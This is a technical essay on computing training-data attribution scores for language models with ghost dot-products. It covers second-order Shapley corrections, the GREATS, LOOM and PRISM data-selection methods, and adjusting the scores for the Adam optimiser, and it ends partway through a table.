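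At each layer, the program adds each training example's products to that example's score. It also rebuilds the batch gradient for the update from the same activations and output gradients, leaving out the query. The ordinary gradient of the summed loss includes the query, so using it would train the model on the example meant to test it.

In the following pseudocode, `A[i]` and `B[i]` have one row per token, `@` is matrix multiplication, `*` is entrywise multiplication, and `.T` is the transpose. The update is plain SGD, and the code covers only the weights of linear layers.

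```
for each training step:
    examples = training batch + [query]
    run the forward pass on examples, keeping A[i] at each layer
    score[i] = 0 for each training example i

    run the backward pass on the SUM of the losses
    at each layer, as soon as the B[i] are ready:
        for each training example i:
            score[i] += sum((A[i] @ A[query].T) * (B[i] @ B[query].T))
        grad[layer] = sum of B[i].T @ A[i] over the training examples
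        discard A and B for this layer

    total[i] += (learning_rate / batch_size) * score[i]
    W[layer] -= (learning_rate / batch_size) * grad[layer]
```

Rebuilding the gradient adds little work. According to Bu and colleagues, a backward pass has two parts that take about the same amount of computation. The first computes the output gradients, and the second combines them with the activations to get the parameter gradients. The rebuild replaces the second part, so the program should turn that part off.

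In PyTorch, Bu and colleagues read the activations and output gradients with hooks, functions that PyTorch calls whenever a layer runs forwards or backwards, and they mark the parameters as not needing gradients. But PyTorch skips the backward pass if no parameter needs a gradient, so they leave a few parameters near the input unmarked. A simpler alternative is to let PyTorch compute the full gradient and then subtract the query's part, `B[query].T @ A[query]`, one layer at a time. This takes slightly more computation and may add rounding errors in 16-bit arithmetic.

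Attribution needs less memory than private training during the backward pass because it can discard each layer's output gradients as soon as it has processed that layer. Private training clips gradients, and it can't build the clipped sum until it has added up the norms over all layers, so Bu and colleagues have to keep every layer's output gradients until the end of the pass.

The code requires a sum of losses because averaging would rescale both the scores and the rebuilt gradient. Suppose the batch has 16 examples and one query, and the software averages the loss over all 17. Every output gradient is then 17 times too small, and every score is 289 times too small. This doesn't affect the ranking if the factor stays the same throughout the run. However, the rebuilt gradient is the sum of 16 gradients divided by 17 instead of 16, so the model takes steps that are about 6% too short. Language-model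 software often averages over tokens, and then the factor changes with the length of the texts, including the query.

Several queries can share the same pass. The program appends them all and computes one score for each pair of training example and query. It should work through the pairs in small groups, because the tables for all the pairs at once can take too much memory. With 16 training examples, 100 queries and 1,024 tokens per text, the tables for a single layer would take about 13 GB in 32-bit numbers.

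### Embeddings, biases and normalisation layers

A transformer also has parameters that are not weights of ordinary linear layers. Bu and colleagues leave the biases out of their method because the weights of linear, embedding and convolution layers make up 99.9% of the parameters. But the remaining parameters could still contribute a larger share of the inner product, and they are easy to include. The table shows what each kind of parameter adds to the inner product of two texts. Primes mark the second text, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and $\hat{x}_t$ is the normalised input at token $t$.

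| Parameter | Contribution to the inner product |
|---|---|
| Weights of a linear layer | $\sum_{t,u} (a_t \cdot a'_u)(b_t \cdot b'_u)$ |
| Bias, or shift of a normalisation layer | $(\sum_t b_t) \cdot (\sum_u b'_u)$ |
| Scale of a normalisation layer | $(\sum_t b_t \odot \hat{x}_t) \cdot (\sum_u b'_u \odot \hat{x}'_u)$ |
| Token embeddings | $\sum b_t \cdot b'_u$ over pairs of positions with the same token |
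| Learned position embeddings | $\sum_t b_t \cdot b'_t$ |

A bias is a number that the layer adds to each output. Goodfellow treats it as an extra weight whose input is always 1. In the first example, this changes the result from $4 \times 2$ to $(4 + 1) \times 2 = 10$, and the extra 2 is $b_1 \cdot b_2$. For texts, it takes less computation to sum the output gradients over the tokens and take one inner product, as in the table. Kong and Muñoz Medina, in *A Unified Fast Gradient Clipping Framework for DP-SGD*, also treat the bias separately, and in their experiments this took far less time and memory than grouping it with the weights.

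A normalisation layer rescales its input to a standard mean and spread, then multiplies each entry by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. The gradients of the scale and the shift each have only as many entries as the layer's width, so the program can form them for each example. With a width of 768, the scale gradients of 16 examples take 49 KB. The formula for the scale gradient uses the values after normalisation but before scaling, and it is easy to use the layer's input by mistake because that is what a hook on the layer provides.

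Looking up a token's embedding is the same as multiplying the embedding table by a vector that has a 1 at the token's position and zeros elsewhere. Two such vectors have an inner product of 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise, which gives the rule in the table. Adding up the output gradients of each distinct token in each text, then comparing the sums only for tokens that occur in both, gives the same result faster.

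Kong and Muñoz Medina's shortcut computes norms even faster, but it assumes that all occurrences of a token in a text have the same output gradient. This holds for a model that just averages its embeddings, but in a transformer the output gradient generally depends on the token's position and context. If a token occurs twice with output gradients $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, its row of the gradient is $(1, 1)$, which has a squared norm of 2, but the shortcut gives 4.

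Many models, including GPT-2, use one table both to embed the input tokens and to compute the scores of the possible next tokens. The table's gradient is then the sum of an input part and an output part, and the inner product of two such sums has four terms. A program that treats the two uses as separate layers leaves out two of them. *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* states its layer-by-layer rule only for networks without shared parameters, and Kong and Muñoz Medina list shared layers as something that their framework does not support. But the missing terms are not hard to compute. Let $x_t$ be the token at position $t$ of one text and $b_t$ the output gradient of its embedding. Let $h'_u$ be the output layer's input at position $u$ of the other text and $c'_u$ its output gradient, which has one entry per token in the vocabulary. The missing term is

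$$\sum_{t,u} c'_u[x_t]\; (b_t \cdot h'_u),$$

where $c'_u[x_t]$ is the entry for token $x_t$. The fourth term is the same with the two texts exchanged.

The rule for linear layers also covers attention, because all of attention's parameters are in linear layers. A convolution is a linear layer applied to many small patches of an image, so patches take the place of tokens. *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) used stored activations and output gradients to form the per-example gradients of convolutional layers. For a layer that fits none of these rules, a program can form the layer's per-example gradients, use them and discard them before moving on, as PyTorch's Opacus library does. The extra memory required is one layer's per-example gradients for one batch.

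### When examples affect each other

The procedure requires each example's loss to depend only on that example. Batch normalisation, which is common in image networks, breaks this condition. It rescales each entry using its mean and spread over the batch, so every example's output depends on all the others. The output gradients of the summed loss then include example $i$'s effect on the losses of the rest of the batch. Appending the query also changes the mean and spread, so measuring the scores alters the training updates. Layer normalisation, the usual choice in transformers, is safe because it works on each token separately. Batch normalisation is also safe if the mean and spread are fixed from earlier training.

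Mixture-of-experts language models can cause a similar problem. They send each token through a few of many subnetworks, called experts. If each expert accepts only a limited number of tokens per batch, the query's tokens can displace training tokens. A loss that compares examples within a batch has the same effect as batch normalisation.

A more common difficulty is packing, where developers place several documents in one sequence to avoid wasting computation on short texts. Wang and colleagues, for example, cut their tokenised dataset into chunks of up to 1,024 tokens, which may each contain parts of several documents. If tokens can attend to earlier documents in the sequence, the loss on the second document depends on the first, and the output gradients at the first document's tokens include this effect. The score of the whole sequence is still correct, but we can't split it cleanly into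 scores for the individual documents.

Many training programs can block attention between documents. The documents then don't interact, so the program can score each one by summing only its own rows of the $T$-by-$T$ table. The query should always have its own sequence.

The scores are still meaningful when examples interact. The batch gradient is still the sum of all the products $b_t a_t^\top$, so the documents' shares add up to the right change in query loss, as long as the query's own gradient comes from a separate pass. However, each share now measures the effect of everything the model computed at a document's tokens, including what it computed there to help predict later documents.

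### Splitting the batch

A batch often doesn't fit in memory, so the program processes it in several parts and adds up their gradients before updating the parameters. Wang and colleagues suggest using this technique, called gradient accumulation, for the ghost dot-product too, though it requires more backward passes. But a pass only computes inner products between examples that are in memory together, so the query has to be available for each part. The simplest solution is to append it to every part. For a batch of 16, one query adds about 6% to the number of examples if the batch is whole and 25% if the program splits it into four parts.

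Alternatively, the program can process the query once and keep the results, because the parameters don't change until the last part is done. For a query of 1,024 tokens, the activations and output gradients of the linear layers in GPT-2 small's twelve blocks take about 0.6 GB, slightly more than the query's gradient, so it may be simpler to store the gradient. The program can then compute each score as $\sum_t b_t \cdot (G_q a_t)$, where $G_q$ is the query's gradient for the layer. *In-Loop Meta-Learning with Gradient-Alignment Reward* compares examples with its batch gradient this way.

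Inner products between training examples, which are needed to correct for overlap within a batch, are harder to recover. A batch of 16 has 120 pairs, but if it is split into four parts of four, only 24 of those pairs are in the same part. The same limits apply when several processors each handle a share of the batch.

### A unit test

Most mistakes in an implementation produce wrong numbers without an error message, so the scores are worth checking against gradients from automatic differentiation. These gradients come from the slow method that Goodfellow describes, which runs a separate backward pass for each example.

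```
use a very small model with 64-bit numbers and no dropout
score, grad = one step of the ghost procedure, without the update

g_q = gradient of the loss on the query alone
for each training example i:
    g[i] = gradient of the loss on example i alone
    direct = sum(g[i] * g_q)
    assert abs(score[i] - direct) < 1e-10 * norm(g[i]) * norm(g_q)

assert grad equals the sum of the g[i], up to rounding
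```

The tolerance depends on the gradient norms because an inner product can be close to zero even when both gradients are large, and dividing by it would exaggerate harmless rounding errors. Dropout has to be off because it switches off random parts of the network during training, and the two methods would switch off different parts.

The small model should contain every kind of layer in the real one, including any shared tables. The texts should differ in length and repeat some tokens, since a test without repeated tokens would not catch a wrong embedding rule. Comparing the layers one by one also helps. A constant factor across all layers usually means that the software averages the loss, while an error in one layer suggests that layer's rule is wrong. The last line of the test detects whether a query was included in the update by mistake.

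The comparison may not show clearly whether a mismatch comes from a wrong formula or from examples that affect each other. To find out, one can replace a training example with another of the same length and rerun the procedure with the same parameters. The activations and output gradients of all the other examples, including the query, should stay the same up to rounding. If they change, something in the forward pass or the loss connects the examples. For packed sequences, the test is to replace one document and check the activations and output gradients at the tokens of the others.

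## Accounting for examples that overlap within a batch

The score $\eta_t\, g_q \cdot g_i$ depends only on the query and example $i$. If a batch contains the same document twice, each copy gets the score it would have had alone, and the pair gets twice that score. But the second copy may lower the query loss less than the first, because both move the parameters in the same direction and the loss can only fall so far in that direction. A correction has to include how the training examples relate to each other. Wang and colleagues derive one from the next term in the expansion of the query loss.

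### The second-order score

The first-order formula treats the query loss as a straight line. The second-order formula adds its curvature, which the Hessian $H$ of the query loss describes. If only a subset $S$ of the batch drives the SGD update, the query loss falls by about

$$U_t(S) \;\approx\; \eta_t \sum_{i \in S} g_q \cdot g_i \;-\; \frac{\eta_t^2}{2} \sum_{i \in S} \sum_{j \in S} g_i^\top H g_j .$$

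The number $g_i^\top H g_j$ measures how much examples $i$ and $j$ overlap in their effect on the query. When it is positive, each example reduces how much the other can contribute.

The effects of examples no longer add up, so it now matters that we use the Shapley value to divide the total. The term with $i = j$ belongs to example $i$ alone. A pair of different examples appears twice in the double sum and costs $\eta_t^2\, g_i^\top H g_j$ in total, but only if both are present. The Shapley value splits this cost equally. With $G$ for the sum of all the gradients in the batch, the score becomes

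$$\phi_i \;=\; \eta_t\, g_q \cdot g_i \;-\; \frac{\eta_t^2}{2}\, g_i^\top H G .$$

Wang and colleagues write both terms with the opposite sign, so their formula adds the second term. The discount is large when an example pushes in the same direction as the rest of the batch and the query loss curves steeply upwards in that direction. If the loss curves downwards there, the discount becomes negative, and two copies of an example are worth more together than the sum of their separate values.

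As a small example, suppose the query loss is $\tfrac12 (w_1^2 + w_2^2)$ and the current parameters are $(1, 1)$. The query gradient is then $(1, 1)$, and $H$ is the identity matrix. Document A has the gradient $(1, 0)$, document B has $(0, 1)$, and the learning rate is 0.5, so each document has a first-order score of $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$.

| Batch | $G$ | Second-order score of each document | Sum | Actual fall in loss |
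|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | (1, 1) | 0.5 − 0.125 × 1 = 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| A and a copy of A | (2, 0) | 0.5 − 0.125 × 2 = 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first-order scores add up to 1 in both batches, which is twice the actual fall in loss for the duplicates. One copy of A alone would lower the loss by 0.375, and the other copy then adds 0.125. The Shapley value gives each copy the average of these two amounts, 0.25. Leaving one copy out of the step and measuring the difference would give each copy only 0.125, so half of the fall would not be attributed to either copy.

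I chose a learning rate of 0.5 to make the effect visible.

At a learning rate of 0.01, a copy of A scores 0.0099 when paired with another copy of A and 0.00995 when paired with B, a difference of half a percent. When the step is small, two copies lower the loss almost twice as much as one, so the first-order score is nearly right.

Wang and colleagues write that many copies of an example in the training set will reduce its contribution, but this reduction applies only to copies in the same batch. With a million documents in random order and batches of 16, the chance that a document shares its batch with one particular copy is about 15 in a million. When copies are in different batches, the later one will often score lower because the model has already learned from the earlier one, which shrinks the later copy's gradient. The first-order score already includes this difference between copies,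 which depends on the order of the data.

### One extra backward pass

The program needs only the vector $HG$, not the full Hessian $H$, which has about 15 quadrillion entries for GPT-2 small. $HG$ is the rate at which the query's gradient changes as the parameters move along $G$, and it is the same for every training example in the batch.

At a linear layer with a single input vector, the query's gradient is $b_q a_q^\top$. Both factors change as the parameters move. If $\dot a_q$ and $\dot b_q$ are their rates of change, the product rule gives $\dot b_q a_q^\top + b_q \dot a_q^\top$ for the layer's part of $HG$. Each term is an outer product, so the rule behind the ghost dot-product applies again:

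$$g_i^\top H G \;=\; \sum_{\text{layers}} \Big[ (a_i \cdot a_q)(b_i \cdot \dot b_q) \;+\; (a_i \cdot \dot a_q)(b_i \cdot b_q) \Big].$$

The ordinary backward pass has already supplied $a_i$, $b_i$, $a_q$ and $b_q$. To get the two rates, Wang and colleagues proceed as follows.

1. The program computes the single number $g_q \cdot G$ from the stored activations and output gradients.
2. It runs a second backward pass on that number, holding the training examples' activations and output gradients constant, so that derivatives flow only through the query's part of the computation. This yields $\dot b_q$ at every layer.
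3. It builds up $\dot a_q$ from the first layer to the last. At each layer it takes the change coming from below and adds the change caused by moving the layer's own weights along $G$.
4. It combines the two rates with the stored $a_i$ and $b_i$ of every training example.

The second pass runs once per step, whatever the batch size, and the program never stores a per-example gradient.

The paper's printed derivation mistakenly drops a factor from the formula for the part with $\dot a_q$. The missing factor, the inner product of the query's and the training example's activations at the earlier layer, is still present a few lines above. The derivation also assumes that only elementwise functions separate the linear layers, which is not true of attention. It is simpler to compute $HG$ by automatic differentiation, as the gradient of $g_q \cdot G$ with $G$ held fixed. This requires one extra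 vector as large as the model, and the result can be used to test the ghost version.

### When the extra pass is worth it

Wang and colleagues measured the error of both expansions on GPT-2. They drew 20 random subsets of a batch, took an SGD step on each subset alone, and compared the actual change in query loss with the predicted one. The table gives the average relative error after they discarded 20% of the results as outliers.

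| Learning rate | First order | Second order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | under 5% | under 2% |
| 0.0001 | under 10% | under 4% |

In theory, the error should shrink as the learning rate does, but here it grows. Wang and colleagues attribute this to rounding, which matters more when the change in loss is tiny. That is plausible, but rounding should affect both expansions about equally, and the second-order expansion was still much more accurate at the lower rate.

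The extra pass roughly halves training speed and hardly changed the results in the paper's applications. In searches of about 320,000 training texts for the source of a heavily paraphrased passage, the source had an average rank of 32.3 with first-order scores and 32.0 with second-order scores. Filtering out documents scored as harmful saved about a quarter of the training steps with either kind of score.

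The first-order score is usually enough for ranking examples. The second-order score makes more sense if batches contain many near-copies (such as several synthetic paraphrases of one fact), if the learning rate is unusually high, or if the scores have to add up closely to the measured fall in loss, for instance because payments depend on them. A developer who is unsure can run the extra pass on a few hundred steps and see whether the scores change. If the run uses Adam, the developer should probably correct for the optimiser first, since the formula above refines the prediction for an SGD step.

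### A cheaper discount from the Gram matrix

The Gram matrix $K$ of a batch contains the inner products of all pairs of training gradients, $K_{ij} = g_i \cdot g_j$. The ghost dot-product can compute it in the ordinary backward pass, as long as the examples are in memory together. If we replace the Hessian with the identity matrix, $g_i^\top H G$ becomes $\sum_j K_{ij}$, the sum of row $i$, and the second pass is unnecessary.

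*GREATS* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses this shortcut to choose training data during the run. At each step the program draws a batch and trains on only half of it. It first picks the example with the highest first-order score. Then it lowers the score of every remaining example $i$ by $\eta_t^2 K_{ij}$, where $j$ is the example just picked, and repeats until it has enough. In the example above, A, its copy and B all start at 0.5. If the program picks A first, the copy drops to 0.25 and B stays at 0.5, so the program picks B next. Only the copy's score is reduced for the overlap, which is sensible when choosing data but would be an odd way to divide credit between identical documents.

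The group justifies the identity matrix by noting that the Hessian is often diagonally dominant, meaning its largest entries lie on the diagonal. But those entries need not equal 1, and their size determines the size of the discount. In one experiment the learning rate was 0.00002, so if an example is as closely aligned with the picked example as with the query, the discount is 0.002% of its score. Unless the software uses a larger constant, the discount will almost never change which examples the program picks.

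In that experiment the group fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on a mix of instruction data, with batches of four and five query examples. Average accuracy on nine subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, was 54.2%, against 50.4% for training on the whole of every batch. I

n view of the tiny discount, the gain probably comes from matching the queries, and avoiding redundancy may have played little part. The evidence is also thin, since every reported accuracy is an even percentage, which suggests about 50 questions per subject and a gain of roughly 17 questions out of 450. When the group pretrained GPT-2 small with queries drawn from the same source as the training data, the improvement was marginal.

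*GREATS* reports that, at step 3,500 of the GPT-2 run, predicted changes in loss correlated more strongly with actual changes when the prediction included the Hessian term. That test used the exact Hessian, so it does not show that the identity matrix is a good substitute.

### Selecting data without a query: LOOM

When there is no query, each example can be compared with the rest of the batch instead. The model is probably learning something general from an example whose gradient aligns with the others. Averaging the example's row in the Gram matrix is one way to measure this alignment, but *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that it favours noisy examples. The row includes $K_{ii}$, the example's inner product with itself, which is large whenever the gradient is large, even if the gradient aligns with no others.

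Suppose the gradients of three ordinary examples each have a squared norm of 2, and every pair of them has an inner product of 1. The gradient of a fourth, mislabelled example has a squared norm of 20 and an inner product of 0 with each of the others.

| Example | Row average | Row average without $K_{ii}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (2 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 1 | (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 ≈ 0.67 |
| Mislabelled | (20 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 5 | 0 |

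Their method, LOOM, uses the averages without $K_{ii}$, which we can write as $c_i$. It looks for a subset of the batch and a set of non-negative weights $w_i$ that make

$$\sum_{i,j} w_i w_j K_{ij} \;-\; 2 \sum_i w_i c_i$$

as small as possible. Up to a constant, this estimates the squared distance between the weighted update and the average gradient over the whole training distribution. The first sum penalises putting weight on similar examples, and the second rewards agreement with the rest of the batch. Chen and colleagues show that the GREATS objective has the same form, with the query inner products in place of $c_i$ and every selected weight fixed at the learning rate. LOOM chooses its weights freely and rescales them afterwards, so its penalty for redundancy does not vanish when the learning rate is small.

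Chen and colleagues fine-tuned two models with LoRA on four tasks covering exam questions, science, arithmetic and programming, keeping 64 of every 128 examples. Compared with training on all 128, this raised average accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 68.5% to 70.9% for Qwen2.5-7B. Putting $K_{ii}$ back lowered Llama's accuracy by 2.8 points, slightly below ordinary training. When they swapped the answers of 20% of the training examples, only 3.6% of the examples LOOM selected had a wrong answer. Most of the benefit seems to come from the weights, because reweighting all 128 examples worked as well as selecting half of them.

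A query still helps when the target differs from the training data. When the training data was a mixed pool of instructions and the test was questions in many languages, GREATS beat LOOM by 1.5 to 1.8 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that LOOM is also vulnerable to duplicates. If the batch above contained a second copy of the mislabelled example, each copy would average $20/4 = 5$ over the other four examples, against 0.5 for the ordinary ones. The data needs deduplication first because the match between the two copies raises both their scores.

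### Selecting data without a query: PRISM

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, instead look for a few examples that can stand in for the whole batch. Their Gram matrix comes from ghost dot-products, after a rescaling that imitates Adam. Example $j$ covers example $i$ to the extent that $i$'s gradient lies along $j$'s:

$$s_{ij} \;=\; \frac{\max(0, K_{ij})^2}{K_{jj}} .$$

This is the part of $i$'s squared norm that a positive multiple of $g_j$ can reproduce. The program repeatedly adds the example that most increases total coverage, counting only the best representative for each $i$. Each example $i$ then adds $\max(0, K_{ij})/K_{jj}$ to the weight of its representative $j$. A second copy of a selected document adds no coverage, so the program skips it and gives the first copy a weight of 2. PRISM therefore avoids training on the duplicate but preserves its effect on the update.

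Tang and colleagues kept 8 of every 16 examples in four fine-tuning experiments. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-1.5B reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 5.14, compared with 5.84 when trained on whole batches.

| Model and test | Whole batch | GREATS | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, hard reasoning tasks (BBH) | 54.2 | 56.4 | 57.6 |
| Mistral-7B, multilingual questions (TyDiQA) | 51.8 | 65.4 | 63.1 |
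| Qwen2.5-7B, school arithmetic (GSM8K) | 74.6 | 76.8 | 77.9 |

As with LOOM, GREATS stayed ahead on the multilingual test, where its query examples carried information that the batch lacked.

The reason PRISM beats whole batches is less clear. Every example covers itself completely, so $K_{ii}$ counts in its favour, which is the flaw Chen and colleagues identified. In the batch of four above, the mislabelled example has a coverage of 20 and an ordinary one has $2 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 3$, so PRISM would pick the mislabelled one first. Yet Tang and colleagues report that outliers made up only 3.7% of the examples selected in a test on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 28.4% for an older method based on distances between gradients.

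The two papers also report conflicting results for that older method. It beat whole-batch training in all four of Tang and colleagues' experiments, but a version of it scored lower in Chen and colleagues' tests, with 53.4% against 54.2% on Llama-3.1-8B. The tasks and batch sizes differ, but the difference in batch size makes the conflict harder to explain, because Chen and colleagues found that a related method did worse with batches of 16 than with larger ones. *PRISM*'s six authors all worked on LOOM too, so neither paper is an independent check on the other.

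## Correcting the score for the Adam optimiser

The score $\eta_t\, g_q \cdot g_i$ describes an SGD step, but runs that use Adam or AdamW never take one. Wang and colleagues left the correction to future work because Adam's normalisation is incompatible with the ghost dot-product. Ding and colleagues derive the linearised Adam score with their Linearized Ghost Approximation. The final formula is short, but the derivation skips several details that matter for implementation.

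### Freezing the optimiser's state

One example's contribution to an Adam step is hard to separate out because the denominator depends on $G_t$, the average gradient of the whole batch. Ding and colleagues get around this with a fixed-state assumption. They freeze the running averages at their values before the step, $m_{t-1}$ and $v_{t-1}$, and let each example update them alone, with $g_i$ in place of $G_t$:

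$$\hat m^{(i)} = \frac{\beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_i}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v^{(i)} = \frac{\beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_i^2}{1-\beta_2^t}.$$

With positive values for helpful examples, the score for the step is then

$$\phi_i \;=\; \eta_t\; g_q \cdot \frac{\hat m^{(i)}}{\sqrt{\hat v^{(i)}} + \epsilon}.$$

Liu and colleagues' library can compute the same per-example update, but only during training, because the formula requires the optimiser's state at the step that used the example.

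Ding and colleagues present $\phi_i$ as a Shapley value on the grounds that an example adds the same amount to every subset of the batch. This would be true if Adam's updates for single examples added up to its update for the whole batch, but they do not. In the earlier example, each of two gradients moves a parameter by $\eta_1$ alone, and the two together also move it by $\eta_1$, but their fixed-state scores would add up to $2\eta_1$. The Shapley properties therefore hold only for an additive utility function substituted for Adam's real one.

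### From Adam's update to a linear score

All products, divisions and roots of lists below are entry by entry. The first moment is already linear in $g_i$, so it splits into a part from the past and a part from the example:

$$\hat m^{(i)} = c_h\, m_{t-1} + c_g\, g_i, \qquad c_h = \frac{\beta_1}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad c_g = \frac{1-\beta_1}{1-\beta_1^t}.$$

With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, these constants settle at 0.9 and 0.1 within a few dozen steps.

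The second moment is the old corrected average plus a change:

$$\hat v^{(i)} = \hat v_{t-1} + c_v\,\big(g_i^2 - \hat v_{t-1}\big), \qquad c_v = \frac{1-\beta_2}{1-\beta_2^t}.$$

The constant $c_v$ is the weight on the new squared gradient. Ding and colleagues write the change as $c_v\, g_i^2$, which leaves out the decay of the old average. When $g_i$ is small, this omission makes every parameter's scaled gradient too small by the same factor, about 5% at step 10 and less than 0.1% at step 1,000.

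Next comes the denominator. Write $D = \sqrt{\hat v_{t-1}} + \epsilon$ for its old value, which Ding and colleagues call $A_t$. The slope of $1/(\sqrt{x} + \epsilon)$ at $x = \hat v_{t-1}$ is about $-1/(2D^3)$ as long as $\epsilon$ is negligible, so with their version of the change

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\hat v^{(i)}} + \epsilon} \;\approx\; \frac{1}{D} - \frac{c_v\, g_i^2}{2D^3}.$$

Multiplying this by $c_h m_{t-1} + c_g g_i$ gives four products.

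| Product | Power of $g_i$ | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| $c_h\, m_{t-1} / D$ | 0 | kept |
| $c_g\, g_i / D$ | 1 | kept |
| $-\,c_h\, c_v\, m_{t-1}\, g_i^2 / (2D^3)$ | 2 | dropped |
| $-\,c_g\, c_v\, g_i^3 / (2D^3)$ | 3 | dropped |

The linearised Adam score is what remains:

$$\phi_i \;\approx\; \eta_t\, g_q \cdot \frac{c_h\, m_{t-1}}{D} \;+\; \eta_t\, g_q \cdot \frac{c_g\, g_i}{D}.$$

Ding and colleagues call the first part the history term and the second the linear gradient term. Neither contains $c_v$, so the correction for the changing variance, which was the reason for the expansion, has dropped out. We could have reached the same formula in one line by using the old denominator from the start.

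*SAFE-DRIFT* (2026), a paper on choosing fine-tuning data, treats Adam as a frozen diagonal preconditioner, which multiplies each parameter's gradient by its own fixed number. The paper acknowledges that no such fixed map can reproduce Adam's complete trajectory.

### Moving the scaling to the query

The standard ghost dot-product can't directly compute the gradient term, although Ding and colleagues write that it now can. In a linear layer with a single input vector, the scaled gradient has the entry $b_j a_k / D_{jk}$ in row $j$ and column $k$. The ghost dot-product relies on summing over the rows and columns separately, which $D_{jk}$ prevents because it generally differs for every weight.

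The solution is to scale the query's gradient instead, since $g_q \cdot (g_i / D) = (g_q / D) \cdot g_i$. At each layer the program forms the query's gradient $G_q$ and divides it by $D$ to get a matrix $M$. The layer's contribution for a training example, before multiplying by $\eta_t c_g$, is then

$$\sum_t b_t \cdot (M a_t),$$

where the sum runs over the example's tokens. No training gradient is ever formed, and the result is exact for the linear formula.

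Take the training example from the earlier calculation, with $a = (1, 2)$ and $b = (3, 1)$, and the same query gradient, now with a scaling:

$$G_q = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ -2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad D = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0.5 \\ -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Then $Ma = (3, -3)$ and $b \cdot (Ma) = 6$. Without the scaling the inner product was 8.

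For a layer of GPT-2 small with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, $M$ takes 9.4 MB, and the program can discard it before moving on. Each query needs its own matrix, so a hundred queries would take 0.94 GB at that layer unless the program processes them in groups.

The same trick helps with stores of compressed gradients. Liu and colleagues point out that Adam's exact per-example update does not commute with a random projection, because the projection mixes parameters that Adam treats separately. With the linear score, a developer can store projections of the raw training gradients and divide a later query's gradient by $D$ before projecting it. The division requires $v$ from the relevant checkpoint. The scores may be noisier, since the projection error grows with the norm of $g_q / D$, and a few parameters with a tiny $D$ can make that norm very large.

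### The history term

The history term is the same for every example $i$ in the batch, so it can't change their ranking within a step, but it does distort the totals.

Suppose the momentum left over from earlier steps lowers the query loss by 0.009, and the new gradients from a batch of 16 examples lower it by another 0.001, for a total of 0.010. The formula of Ding and colleagues gives each example the full 0.009. It also uses $g_i$ where the real step uses $g_i/16$, so the gradient terms add up to 0.016 instead of 0.001. The scores then sum to $16 \times 0.009 + 0.016 = 0.16$, which is 16 times the actual fall in loss.

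Dividing every score by 16 corrects the sum, but an example whose gradient is zero would still receive $0.009/16 \approx 0.0006$, about nine times the average credit for a fresh gradient. This breaks the Shapley rule that a player who contributes nothing receives zero credit. The momentum moves the parameters regardless of which examples in the batch are included, so it should cancel when we subtract $U(S)$ from $U(S \cup \{z\})$. A Shapley value for the step therefore has no history term. AdamW's weight decay, which shrinks all parameters slightly at every step, cancels for the same reason.

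Over a whole run, the history term can also change the rankings, because documents are used in different steps. Suppose two documents have the same gradient term, but the first happened to be in a batch when the momentum was lowering the query loss, and the second in a batch when it was raising the loss. With the history term included, the first document ranks higher because of its place in the data order. A program that ranks documents from different batches should leave the term out.

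### When a gradient takes effect

Omitting the history term leaves open which examples should get credit for it. The momentum carried into each step consists of gradients from earlier batches. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that with $\beta_1 = 0.9$, the current gradient contributes 10% of the momentum and past gradients contribute 90%. An example's gradient therefore exerts 10% of its total weight at its own step, 9% at the next, and 8.1% at the one after, reaching a total of about 90% after 22 steps.

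The gradient term counts only the tenth of an example's effect that acts immediately. The rest appears in the history terms of later steps, mixed with the gradients of other examples. Keeping those terms gives the credit to the wrong examples. Dropping them leaves the rest of the effect out of the scores, which in a long training run where conditions change slowly will add up to roughly a tenth of the fall in query loss.

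The missing credit may not matter much for a ranking. If the query's gradient and the scaling $D$ barely change over the next twenty steps, the later pushes affect the query in the same way as the first one, so leaving them out lowers every example's score by the same factor of ten. *SAFE-DRIFT* in effect makes this assumption, since its formula for an Adam step, $\eta\, g_i / D$, omits the factor $c_g$ and so counts the whole gradient at once. That is probably the better choice for totals as well.

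The assumption is weaker early in training, when the query's gradient changes quickly. A document could push the parameters in a direction that helps the query at its own step but hurts it ten steps later, after the model has already learned what it can from the document. Computing these delayed pushes exactly would require the inner product of each training gradient with the query gradients of the following steps, so the program would have to keep every recent example's activations and output gradients until those steps. For GPT-2 small, these take about 0.6 GB per text, so 22 batches of 16 texts would need about 210 GB. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* tracks the delayed effects by unrolling the later steps, which is a different calculation and requires more compute.

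A gradient also affects later steps through Adam's second moment. Kim (2026), in *Second-Moment Memory in Coordinatewise Adam*, points out that a rare large gradient occurs only once, but its square stays in Adam's denominator for many steps. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the square takes about 700 steps to lose half its weight. During that time, it shrinks the updates that other examples make to the same parameter. A score for a single step leaves out this effect.

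### How the error changes over a run

How much does it cost to drop the variance correction? Consider one parameter with $\hat v_{t-1} = 1$, no momentum from the past and a negligible $\epsilon$. The example has a gradient of 3, three times the typical size. Under the fixed-state assumption, Adam multiplies $c_g\, g_i$ by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + c_v\,(9 - 1)}}.$$

The expansion replaces this factor with $1 - 4.5\, c_v$, and the linearised score replaces it with 1. The table uses $\beta_2 = 0.999$.

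| Step | Weight $c_v$ | Exact factor | With the expansion | Linearised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 | undefined | undefined |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | −1.25 | 1 |
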